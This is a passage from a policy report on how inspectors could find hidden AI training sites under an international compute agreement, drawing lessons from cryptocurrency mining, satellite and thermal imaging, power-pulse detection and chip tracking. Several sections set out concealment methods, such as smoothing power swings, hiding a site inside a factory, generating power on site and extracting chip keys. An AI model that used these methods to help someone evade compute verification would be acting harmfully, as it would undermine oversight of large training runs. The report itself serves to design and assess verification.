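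Newer software also makes repairs less urgent. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the chips into groups that train separately and don't wait for a group that has failed. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing once a year on average, the cluster did useful work only 40% of the time with ordinary training, even when training could continue on fewer chips. With 16 separate groups, it did useful work 86% of the time.

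This would matter less to a hidden site with a few thousand chips, because they would fail rarely enough for ordinary methods to handle. It would help more if the chips were spread over many buildings, where a technician might take a day to reach a fault.

Technicians may report a secret project. MIRI argues that a large scattered run would need people to visit tens of thousands of sites, and that nobody could guarantee their silence. That argument is strong for the largest runs but much weaker for a run just above the strictest limit, which a small, loyal team might manage. Even a small team would need engineers who can train a model, and the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would monitor where AI researchers work. The owner of an unlicensed mine needs only someone who can connect rigs to power and the internet.

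### Moving a cluster

A miner who moves 25 old S19s loses income worth about 2% of the machines' value. Moving AI chips would take longer because the network connecting them is so complex. Teague and colleagues describe a design for 8,192 chips with 256 switches connected to another 36. The copper cables between racks reach about 3 metres and the cheaper optical ones about 50, so the racks have to stand close together.

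Financially, though, the delay might cost the owner no more than it would cost a miner. Suppose a move takes three weeks and the owner writes off each H100 over four years. At $25,000 a chip, the price Rahman uses, an idle day costs about $17 and the three weeks about $360, or 1.4% of the chip's price. This excludes the cost of preparing another building.

Time is a bigger problem, because three weeks of moving is about a fifth of a 100-day training run, and the operator may be racing to finish before inspectors arrive. Moving a few racks at a time, as miners can do with rigs, would slow the training, and might stop it if the remaining chips couldn't hold the whole model. The new building would also need perhaps a megawatt or more of power, so a power company would have to connect it, as it would a large mine.

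An operator who already had chips at a second site could leave the first cluster behind and move only the model.

### What a seizure would leave behind

AI chips are worth much more than mining rigs that use the same amount of power. A megawatt of new rigs would cost about $1.3 million, based on a mining company's 2024 prices cited by Epoch AI. A megawatt of used S19 rigs, at $380 each, would cost only about $115,000. The same power can run 670 to 1,000 H100s, which would cost $17 million to $25 million without their servers. Losing the chips would hurt their owner far more than losing rigs hurts a miner, particularly if export controls or a registry made replacements hard to buy.

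Yet seizing the chips may not end the project. Operators regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so that they can resume training after a fault. A model with 671 billion numbers, each stored in two bytes, takes up about 1.3 terabytes and fits on a portable disk. The extra data needed to resume training smoothly can take up several times as much space, but someone could still carry it out of the building or send it over the internet.

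Suppose police seize a site with 10,000 H100s on the fiftieth day of a training run. By then the model has received about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, already above two of the four draft limits. If the operator has kept a checkpoint elsewhere, other chips can continue from the fiftieth day. A miner also keeps the coins mined before a raid, but they don't help the next mine earn faster.

A partly trained model may also be useful as it is. An operator could improve it by fine-tuning, or training it further on a smaller amount of selected data. Scher and colleagues would forbid fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of their limit for training a model from the start. Running at 40% of peak performance, 100 H100s would reach that limit in about a month while drawing as much power as 30 to 45 mining rigs. So after a raid on a large site, inspectors might have to look for a much smaller one.

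In a scattered run, seizing one site would accomplish even less. Each site in the Covenant-72B run held a complete copy of the model, and Lidin and colleagues published checkpoints from the middle of training and the final version. Even if police had seized every machine involved, anyone who had downloaded a checkpoint could have continued the training. In the Pluralis-8B run, each contributor held only one of seven parts of the model. A raid on one contributor would have given investigators only that part, and other contributors with copies of it could have continued the run.

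## Searching for AI sites by electricity use and heat

Malaysia's power company finds cryptocurrency miners mainly by looking for stolen electricity. An AI operator can easily afford to pay for electricity, so inspectors searching for a hidden AI site would have to look for its electricity use, or for its heat and cooling equipment.

AI chips, like mining rigs, turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site with 10,000 H100s has to get rid of at least 10 MW of heat day and night.

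### What satellite photographs show

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the traces of an AI site fade as it shrinks from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 1,000 to 100. They assume 1 kW per chip, so these sites draw 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW. A satellite can photograph any of them without the host country's permission. The cooling equipment is the most useful thing in the picture because the chips are indoors.

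| Size of site | Cooling equipment | Where similar equipment is common | Other steady loads of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | Mines, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants |
| 1,000 H100s, 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Hospitals, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
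| 100 H100s, 100 kW | A few small units with outdoor condensers | Ordinary shops and businesses | Millions of commercial customers in the United States alone |

A 10 MW site stands out because it has a row of large cooling towers beside a small building. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers of the necessary size make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

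A 1 MW site has equipment that looks like a hotel's. A 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The 10 MW figure is partly based on a small test by Joshua Clymer, who trained a program to recognise data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The test therefore did not cover sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites, because a program that detected half of them would still miss all four one time in 16.

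The false alarm rate also matters when searching a whole country. In a country with a million commercial buildings, a classifier that wrongly flags one in a thousand would give analysts 1,000 false alarms to check, even if it never missed a large AI site.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one public study can't establish the smallest site anyone can detect. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they admit to. But the estimates assume that the owner isn't hiding anything, and Koopmanschap and Barten call deliberate concealment "under-investigated". They conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

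An owner could hide a 10 MW site inside a factory that already has cooling towers. The towers would look normal for the building, so the photograph would lose its most useful clue. The 10 MW limit is therefore best read as applying to owners who don't try to hide their sites this way.

Whether this matters depends on which draft agreement is in force. A site with 10,000 H100s could break either of the two stricter training limits, but a 100-day run at the loosest limit would need about 290,000 H100s. A site that large would be 29 times the size at which Clymer's classifier found every site, and its owner would struggle to disguise it as a commercial building such as a supermarket.

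### Epoch AI's catalogue

Epoch AI runs the best-known public search for AI data centres. It now lists 96 sites with a combined capacity of 15.1 GW for their computing equipment, an average of 157 MW each. It estimates that it had covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity by 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. A year earlier the estimate was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

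The researchers usually have a lead before they look at satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land in images of the county and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. To tell a data centre from a warehouse, they look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. They get much of the remaining information from building permits and company statements.

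A hidden site would have no press release, and its permits might describe a factory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author worked on Epoch AI's project, describes satellite photographs as good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. The photographs can also expose a false declaration. In April 2025, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

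Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about using satellites as a first filter, at least for sites above 10 MW. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Clymer's classifier had to recognise data centres in a sample, while Epoch AI has to find them among all the other buildings in a country. Epoch AI's task is closer to an inspector's job.

Most of the capacity missing from the catalogue is probably not hidden. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also warns that many sites under 100 MW may be too obscure for anyone to have reported, even though their owners were not trying to evade an agreement. 100 MW is ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to begin failing.

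Once Epoch AI has found a site, it can estimate the site's power use from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, close to the figure of about 212 MW derived from a permit document. But the method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for the building.

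Some large sites lack the main clue, which is obvious fans outside. A standard Amazon Web Services data centre has none, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips, which probably draw more than 10 MW. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space, but an owner who cared more about secrecy than cost could keep using it.

### Aerial surveys and thermal images

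Planes and drones can photograph a building from the side and capture details a few centimetres across. They need access to the airspace, which a country with something to hide would probably refuse. They also photograph only the outside of the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to have much the same difficulty with small sites as satellites do.

Aerial photographs are most useful when somebody already suspects a site. The location of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis was public knowledge, and the company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines there. Photographs from a plane showed 35 in the spring of 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and xAI began removing the extra ones after residents complained.

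Thermal images record heat, so they can show whether equipment is running. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a satellite image of one of the largest bitcoin mines in the United States, in Rockdale. The cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards appear warm where they are in use. SatVu, which sells such images, says they reveal which parts of the site are active. That is plausible, but the company pointed its satellite at a famous mine and did not have to pick it out from all the other warm buildings in Texas.

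The image has a resolution of 3.5 metres, so each pixel covers about 12 square metres. A 2,000-square-metre building fills about 160 pixels, and a 12-metre container fills two or three. On Landsat 8, an older satellite with thermal pixels 100 metres across, the same building would fill a fifth of one pixel, and its heat would blend with that of its surroundings.

SatVu's resolution should therefore be enough to see a 10 MW site, and probably a 1 MW one, but analysts might still be unable to recognise either as a data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking whether a building's temperature stays within a narrow range throughout the day, because a data centre's chips run constantly. That would help to exclude an office that cools down at night, but not a bitcoin mine. Analysts would also need several images taken at different hours, and clouds would spoil some of them.

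Heat is more informative at a site that inspectors already know about. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data centre building in Vineland, New Jersey, that was due to start up in October 2025. The rooftop cooling units were installed but cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring and is not a neutral judge, but the reasoning is sound for a building of that size. Inspectors could use the same check on a data centre required to shut down under an agreement.

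### Steady loads that are not AI

Utility records could show large electrical loads in buildings that look ordinary from above. Inspectors would need the utility's cooperation, and if the government ran the site, the records might be falsified.

In hourly electricity records, AI training resembles a factory that runs day and night. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes it as a fairly constant industrial load, with chips often running at close to 80% utilisation. The load from inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, rises and falls with user demand over the day and the week.

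A search for constant loads would therefore find training sites, but also many other facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. Most data centres do not train AI models. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters and chemical plants also run around the clock.

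A training run at the strictest draft limit would draw roughly 100 kW. At that level there are too many possible sites to check, since even a cold store could easily use as much.

Inspectors could shorten the list by comparing a customer's electricity use with its visible business activity, such as the metal a smelter ships or the food delivered to a cold store. Shuraev, the Kazakh activist, used this reasoning when he suspected that a metals plant was hiding a cryptocurrency mine. An AI site hidden in a working factory would raise the electricity used per tonne of product. The increase would be harder to notice if the site were small relative to the factory, so a 10 MW site could easily go unnoticed in a smelter that uses several hundred megawatts.

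### The pulse of a training run

Training uses a steady amount of power over hours, but its power use swings sharply over seconds. The chips calculate at nearly full power, then wait while they exchange results, then start again. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) describes the load as a square wave that jumps between high and low power. In measurements of large training jobs on H100s, each cycle lasted from one second to a few tens of seconds.

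These swings can reach the public grid. Dominion, a power company in Virginia, recorded one that repeated about once every 2.5 seconds. It looked at first like a grid stability problem, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026).

A bitcoin mine should not produce such a pulse. Its rigs run independently, so their small variations mostly cancel out. The pulse could therefore distinguish training from mining, which neither the size of the load nor the heat can do.

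An ordinary meter that records energy every 15 minutes would miss this pattern because it would average 360 of Dominion's cycles into each reading. Inspectors would need an instrument that takes several readings a second, installed on the site's own supply line or at a nearby substation. That is practical for checking a few suspected sites but not for searching thousands of customers.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested several methods of recognising training from its power use, with 200 five-minute power traces of each kind of load. Every method still detected a training run when unrelated work made up half of the load on the meter. But some loads that were not training also scored as training, including a decoy that does the computation for updating a model and then discards the result.

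The decoy is a bigger problem for monitoring declared data centres than for finding hidden ones. It runs on AI chips, so an inspector who followed its signal to an unregistered building would still find hidden compute. False alarms from other industries would waste more time than the decoy would. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that an official at the body responsible for grid reliability in Texas compared AI data centres to steel mills, because both can change their load very quickly. But an electric furnace's load tends to fluctuate irregularly, while the load from a training run repeats roughly the same cycle for weeks.

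An operator can also smooth out the pulse in its power use. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes doing this by storing energy near the servers and controlling how quickly the chips change their power draw. The equipment would not be suspicious, because large power swings can damage the service to other customers and legal data centres have good reason to prevent them.

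Newer training methods might weaken the pulse without any such equipment. In Google DeepMind's method, groups of chips train separately and would presumably pause at different moments. If 16 equal groups paused at random times relative to one another, the swing in their combined load would typically be a quarter as large as if all the chips paused together.

The evidence does not yet show how often inspectors would be wrong on a real grid. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) modelled the load because real measurements were lacking, and *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* says that almost all research on these effects uses synthetic profiles or ones derived from readings inside the data centre. A clear pulse would be a good reason to inspect a building, but its absence would not prove that nobody was training a model there.

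### AI chips in a legal mine

A legal bitcoin mine already has a large grid connection and a substation, which can take years to obtain. That makes it attractive for AI hosting, which means renting out space and power for AI chips. An average site on the American government's list of mines could power 50,000 to 75,000 H100s. Once mines start converting, inspectors can no longer assume that a known mine's steady load comes from mining.

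If the owner of a 75 MW mine replaced 10 MW of rigs with 10 MW of AI chips, the load would still be 75 MW, so the utility might see no change. Satellite images might show a difference, because AI chips usually need chillers, while many mines just blow air past the rigs with fans. AI data centres also normally have backup generators, which are of little use to a miner, who loses only some income in a power cut.

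A change in a mine's operating hours could be another clue to hidden AI training. Some legal mines switch off when power is scarce, and Iran shuts down its licensed mines for about four months every summer. AI chips hidden in an Iranian mine would have to stop too, or draw power when the mine was supposed to be idle. But a hundred-day training run would easily fit into the eight months between shutdowns, so the operator might not have to do either.

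Inspectors could also compare a mine's electricity use with its hashrate, which its mining pool can report. Ten megawatts of Antminer S19s produce about 0.29 EH/s, so the hashrate should fall by that much if AI chips replace them. But the newer S21 uses about half as much electricity per hash, so an owner who upgraded the remaining rigs could keep the old hashrate and use the saved electricity for AI chips. Inspectors would need to know which models the mine was running, and the surest way to find out is to count them on site.

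### A search for a 10-megawatt site

Abkhazia and Iran show how much the difficulty of finding a hidden AI site depends on the size of the country. Suppose each has a hidden site with 10,000 H100s that draws 10 MW from the public grid, and the operator pays for the electricity.

JAMnews reports that Abkhazia uses 3 billion kWh a year, an average load of about 342 MW, so the site would account for 3% of it. The authorities say consumption has since fallen by almost a third, which would raise the share to over 4%. The site would account for 0.014% of the load on Iran's grid at 70,000 MW, roughly its summer peak.

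| | Abkhazia | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Load used for comparison | 342 MW average | 70,000 MW at peak |
| Share taken by a 10 MW site | 2.9% | 0.014% |
| Number of customers like it, if they use a quarter of the average load | about 9 | about 1,000 |
| Time for one team to visit one customer a day | 9 days | nearly 3 years |
| Approximate land area | 8,700 km² | 1.65 million km² |

The power company in Abkhazia would probably notice an extra 10 MW, especially on a mild night when other demand changes little. It would probably assume the load came from about 3,000 mining rigs. Readings at each substation could narrow the search to one district, where a customer of that size would be hard to overlook.

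Iran's total electricity use would not help inspectors find a hidden AI site, because official estimates of the load from mining differ by as much as 1,000 MW, enough to power a hundred 10 MW sites. Inspectors would have to start from a list of large customers with constant loads.

The number of customers in the table is a guess for illustration. It assumes that customers drawing about 10 MW each together use a quarter of each country's average load, taking Iran's average as 40,000 MW. Ten teams of inspectors could visit 1,000 Iranian customers in 100 days. But a large training run could finish in that time, so inspectors visiting sites in random order would often arrive too late.

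Inspectors could use the records to decide which sites to visit first. An AI site full of H100s can't have been running before Nvidia began selling them in 2022, so a smelter with the same load since 2015 could wait. If a tenth of the customers had connected or markedly changed their load since 2022, ten teams could visit them all in ten days. The operator of an AI site could try to stay off the list by splitting the load among ten 1 MW accounts, much as Abkhaz miners split their farms among several owners. Substation readings would still show the combined load.

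Inspectors would then compare the list with satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that power use and appearance are independent clues, so using both narrows the search more than using either alone. Their argument holds for a site that looks ordinary but uses too much power, but it holds less well for false alarms. A chemical plant with a large constant load also has large cooling equipment, so both checks would flag it.

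Photographing all of Abkhazia or Iran would be fairly cheap. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $15, one full set of images would cost about $130,000 for Abkhazia and $25 million for Iran. Images sharp enough to show cooling equipment could cost far more, but inspectors could limit those to industrial areas and the land around substations.

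Someone eventually has to enter the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise says that satellite and infrared images are likely to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. It also suggests asking the companies that supply data centres, because these buildings contain many specialised components besides the chips. For example, a chiller maker's customer list might reveal a data centre that could not be identified from its appearance or electricity bill.

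### The same site with its own generator

A site that generates its own electricity does not appear in the utility's records. Its share of the public load is zero in both countries, so having few large customers no longer helps Abkhazia find it. Koopmanschap and Barten consider self-generation a relatively straightforward way to hide a site of any size. They add that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power may make the practice look normal.

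The generator also leaves traces, because its fuel has to be delivered. If it gets 4 kWh of electricity from a litre of diesel, a 10 MW site burns 2,500 litres an hour, or 60,000 litres a day. That takes two 30,000-litre tanker lorries a day, or 200 over a hundred-day training run. At a dollar a litre, the fuel for the run would cost $6 million, compared with about $250 million for the chips. The lorries are a bigger problem for the operator, because drivers and neighbours can count them.

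Generating power on site also produces more heat. At 40% efficiency, a generator must burn 25 MW of fuel to make 10 MW of electricity, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat at the engine or the chips. The site would give off two and a half times as much heat as it would on the grid, so keeping it out of the utility's records would make it easier to see in a thermal image. Large generators also have exhaust stacks that show up in ordinary photographs.

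Satellites can detect some exhaust gases too. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports measuring pollution from the gas plant in Mississippi that powers Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre about 1.5 km away in Memphis. The data centre uses nearly 1,000 MW. A 10 MW generator that burned its fuel equally cleanly would produce about a hundredth as much pollution. The instrument measures pollution in patches of 2 by 4.5 km, so the generator's plume would probably be indistinguishable from the emissions of traffic and other industry. The instrument covers the United States but not Iran, so inspectors there would need a different one.

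An operator using gas from a pipeline would not need the tanker lorries. Inspectors could look for an unusual customer in the gas company's records, but they would need the company's cooperation, just as they needed the power company's. In Abkhazia, an operator could use a small hydroelectric plant, as some miners do. The plant would need no fuel and produce no exhaust, but low water in winter might interrupt the training.

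Without utility records, inspectors would mostly be searching for buildings. Iran has about 190 times as much land as Abkhazia, so it would still be much harder to search. Inspectors in both countries would depend on images, fuel records and people who had noticed something odd.

For a site at the strictest draft limit, even the fuel would attract little attention. At 130 kW, a generator would burn about 780 litres of diesel a day. One tanker load would last more than five weeks, and the 90-day run would need three deliveries.

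### Sites under the sea

An operator could hide the heat by putting the chips on the seabed. Teague and colleagues considered an underwater site with 100,000 H100s, which would release 150 to 200 MW of heat into the water. At the depth of existing underwater data centres, about 35 metres, the heat would usually disperse before it became noticeable at the surface. They estimated that even a current of about 0.17 metres a second would hide 200 MW. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 km away, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

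Construction would be much easier to see. The operator would need dozens of steel capsules, which few shipyards can build, and power cables from the shore, which perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Satellites can track those ships and monitor the shipyards. If the operator finished the work before an agreement took effect, inspectors could only hope to spot repair ships, which would probably have to return often because large training clusters break down frequently.

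Teague and colleagues think an evader would be more likely to choose a mine tunnel or an ordinary industrial building, because technicians could reach the chips easily and the equipment could arrive in normal deliveries. Ground sensors might pick up vibrations from fans and compressors in a tunnel, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that somebody first has to suspect the site and put sensors nearby.

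## Acting against an AI site that its host government protects

Inspectors who find a hidden AI site still need somebody to close it. That would normally be the local police, and the history of mining gives some reason to doubt that they would act. The argument runs as follows:

1. Mines survived although officials could see them.
2. They survived because officials gained from them.
3. A hidden AI site could offer officials as much.
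4. Local enforcement would therefore fail against AI sites too.

### From tolerated mines to tolerated AI sites

Officials could certainly see the large mines in Kazakhstan and Venezuela, but probably not most of the rigs in Iranian homes. The power company would notice a site with 10,000 H100s as easily as a large mine, but local officials might really not know about a site at the strictest draft limit.

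There is less evidence that mines stayed open because officials profited from them. The best evidence comes from East Kazakhstan, where power companies allegedly made about $16.5 million by diverting electricity to miners. In Abkhazia and Iran, claims that mines had well-connected owners remain unproven. Some governments also tolerated mining because it cost them little, as Abkhazia's did while Russia was covering the electricity shortfall. A government that is indifferent to a site may close it when a foreign government asks, but an official who profits from the site will try to keep it open.

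An AI developer could easily match what miners paid. The alleged profit in East Kazakhstan is about $165,000 per megawatt per year. At that rate, protecting a 10 MW site through a 100-day training run would cost about $450,000, or 0.2% of the $250 million its chips would cost. A 10 MW mine full of Antminer S19s would produce coins worth only about $740,000 in the same period, at the hashprice of late November 2026. However, a mine can pay its protectors out of income, while a forbidden training run earns nothing until somebody can use the model. The developer would therefore need another source of money for bribes, unless the government wanted the model for itself and did not need a bribe.

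So the local police might well leave the site alone. They would also get fewer complaints about it than about a cryptocurrency mine, because a developer who pays the electricity bill and chooses a place where the grid has spare capacity doesn't harm the neighbours or the power company.

Foreign governments, however, would care much more about a forbidden AI site than they did about mining. A mine in Aragua mostly harmed locals. A government that had limited its own AI companies would see a hidden site abroad as a threat because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out, restraint by one side can leave it at a strategic disadvantage.

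The mining record therefore suggests only that local enforcement would probably fail against a protected AI site. It doesn't show that the site would survive, because very little of the pressure on miners came from abroad. Foreign governments could try to keep chips out of the site, send inspectors and recruit informers, or put pressure on the host government.

### Why mining says little about tracking chips

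Manufacturers sold mining rigs openly, and nobody seriously tried to restrict the world's supply. Mining survived while its hardware was easy to replace, so its survival is almost no evidence about whether governments could keep track of AI chips if they tried.

AI chips have a much narrower supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, which only three companies make.

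Koopmanschap and Barten propose following every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building, and halting production at any factory whose chips inspectors can't follow. They expect the plan to work today. For some years, nobody could evade it by building a secret factory, because a factory for such chips is too large and complex to hide. But they assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal and commercial problems as well as sovereignty problems, such as a government protecting a site.

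If the plan worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because no chips made afterwards could be hidden. The chips already in circulation would be the main difficulty.

### The chips that nobody has traced

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. (Epoch's estimate that the whole world had 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 is a separate figure.)

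Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". That figure is their judgement and does not come from a count. Most of the untraced chips are probably in ordinary use at companies and universities that nobody has looked into. Inspectors also cannot tell which building a chip is in just from knowing who owns it.

How much the gap matters depends on the training limit. The table assumes the untraced chips are as fast as H100s and run at 40% of their peak speed.

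| Draft agreement | H100s needed for a 100-day run at the limit | Share of all 20.2 million chips | Share of a million untraced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.0014% | 0.03% |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 0.014% | 0.3% |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre, 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 1.4% | 29% |

A registry could miss no more than about one chip in 70,000 if it had to rule out a run at the strictest limit, or one in 70 at the loosest. An evader would also have to gather nearly a third of the untraced chips without any seller disclosing the sales.

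### What chip smugglers have managed

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling cases since then suggest roughly how many chips can go missing.

In October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, on charges of smuggling over $300 million of servers to China. Prosecutors say he gave manufacturers false papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where the servers could be sent without a licence, and that freight companies then sent them on to China (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026).

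One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips and cost about $7.6 million. If each server held the usual eight chips, the order contained 216 H100s, which could reach the strictest draft limit in about 135 days. At that price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in five weeks.

After those 27 servers left for Kuala Lumpur, one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all of them had gone to China. The official may only have asked where the servers were, so the email doesn't show that he or she helped. But if the allegation is true, somebody in the Malaysian government knew about the diversion long before the arrest. The shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, so the buyers have had about two years to use the chips.

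The largest case concerns Super Micro, an American server maker. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including the company's co-founder, with diverting at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China and using fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. The co-founder pleaded not guilty. At the price of Lui's order, $2.5 billion would buy about 71,000 H100s, though the servers may have held newer and more expensive chips.

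Other cases suggest smugglers have several routes. In November 2025 American prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that nine people faced indictment in Taiwan in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

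Smugglers can evidently move enough chips for a forbidden training run. But these cases occurred when a buyer in Malaysia needed no licence and seldom had to prove that the chips had stayed there. With a registry and regular inspections, inspectors would have found Lui's 27 servers missing at the next count. The cases are better evidence of how weak export controls were than of how well chip tracking would work, since hardly anyone had tried it.

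### Making chips report their location

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a signal from a server whose location inspectors know. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the answer takes sets a limit on the chip's distance:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance, c is the speed of light (300,000 km a second) and t is the time between sending the signal and receiving the answer. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,500 km away. An answer from Beijing, about 4,300 km away, would take at least 29 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay its answer but cannot speed it up.

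Each chip has to sign its answers with a secret key, or any computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer for it. Scher and Thiergart consider this reliance on a key the main weakness, because an owner who extracts the key can leave it on a cheap computer at the declared address and move the chip elsewhere. Government engineers with time and equipment are the most likely to extract a key, so the method is least reliable against a state.

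The United States is moving towards a requirement of this kind. The Chip Security Act would accept site inspections, company statements or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A House committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The committee's version did not require manufacturers to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and it let the commerce secretary waive some of the rules, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

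The chip makers' trade association has publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could meet them, though never in writing. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia has since announced that companies outside the United States that buy its chips to rent out computing must install software that can report the chips' location for American audits. Some form of tracking is therefore feasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

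The operator of a protected site would not cooperate and could disconnect the chips. Inspectors would then know which chips had stopped responding and where they had last been. If 10,000 chips stopped responding in one country within a month, inspectors would know which government to question. They would get no such warning about chips sold before tracking began. The act would cover only chips exported or transferred after the Commerce Department sets its requirements, and setting them could take up to a year.

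### Inspectors and informers

Scher and Thiergart also describe a simpler method that needs no new technology and that inspectors could use immediately. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. However, the host has to let them in.

MIRI's proposal relies partly on challenge inspections to find undeclared sites. The United States and China could inspect places at random or inspect a site they suspected. A random visit would be unlikely to find one hidden building in a large country, so most challenge inspections would depend on a lead.

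Inspectors would have to arrive before the operator could clear the building, as the mining company BigBlock did in Kazakhstan after a warning. If a cluster with thousands of chips takes about three weeks to move, inspectors who give a few days' notice should still find the hardware, although the operator could take a copy of the model. Inspections on a fixed schedule would give the operator plenty of time to move the chips too. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes this objection to the American bill, which lets the Commerce Department decide whether to use audits and requires only that they be "periodic" if it does. She says she has no legal experience, but the Kazakh case supports her point.

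The alleged deception in the Super Micro case suggests that inspectors who count boxes may be counting dummies. They should therefore also test a sample of chips with a calculation that only a working chip could finish in time.

People who work at a site may be a better source of evidence than the building itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes learning from them through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage. Governments could start using these methods soon, but it is uncertain how well they would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. Espionage may not need the host's consent, but other countries would find its results harder to check. Scher and Thiergart are more confident and expect both whistleblowing and interviews to be effective.

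Mining offers little support for that confidence, since Iran's rewards had no obvious effect on seizures, but Iran was offering about $20 per machine. A bill that the US Senate passed in 2026 would give people who report chip smuggling between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A $10 million fine would bring the informer $1 million to $3 million. The bill still needed House approval. Paying informers from fines also works better against companies than governments, because a state that runs its own hidden site is unlikely to pay a fine. A reward for exposing such a site would need another source of money.

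An informer in a protecting country would also be in danger, because a technician who reported the site to the local police might be alerting the people who protect it. MIRI's draft offers informers a safe harbour. In practice, this would have to include a way to contact a foreign government and somewhere to live afterwards, probably for the informer's family as well.

### When a state refuses or never joined

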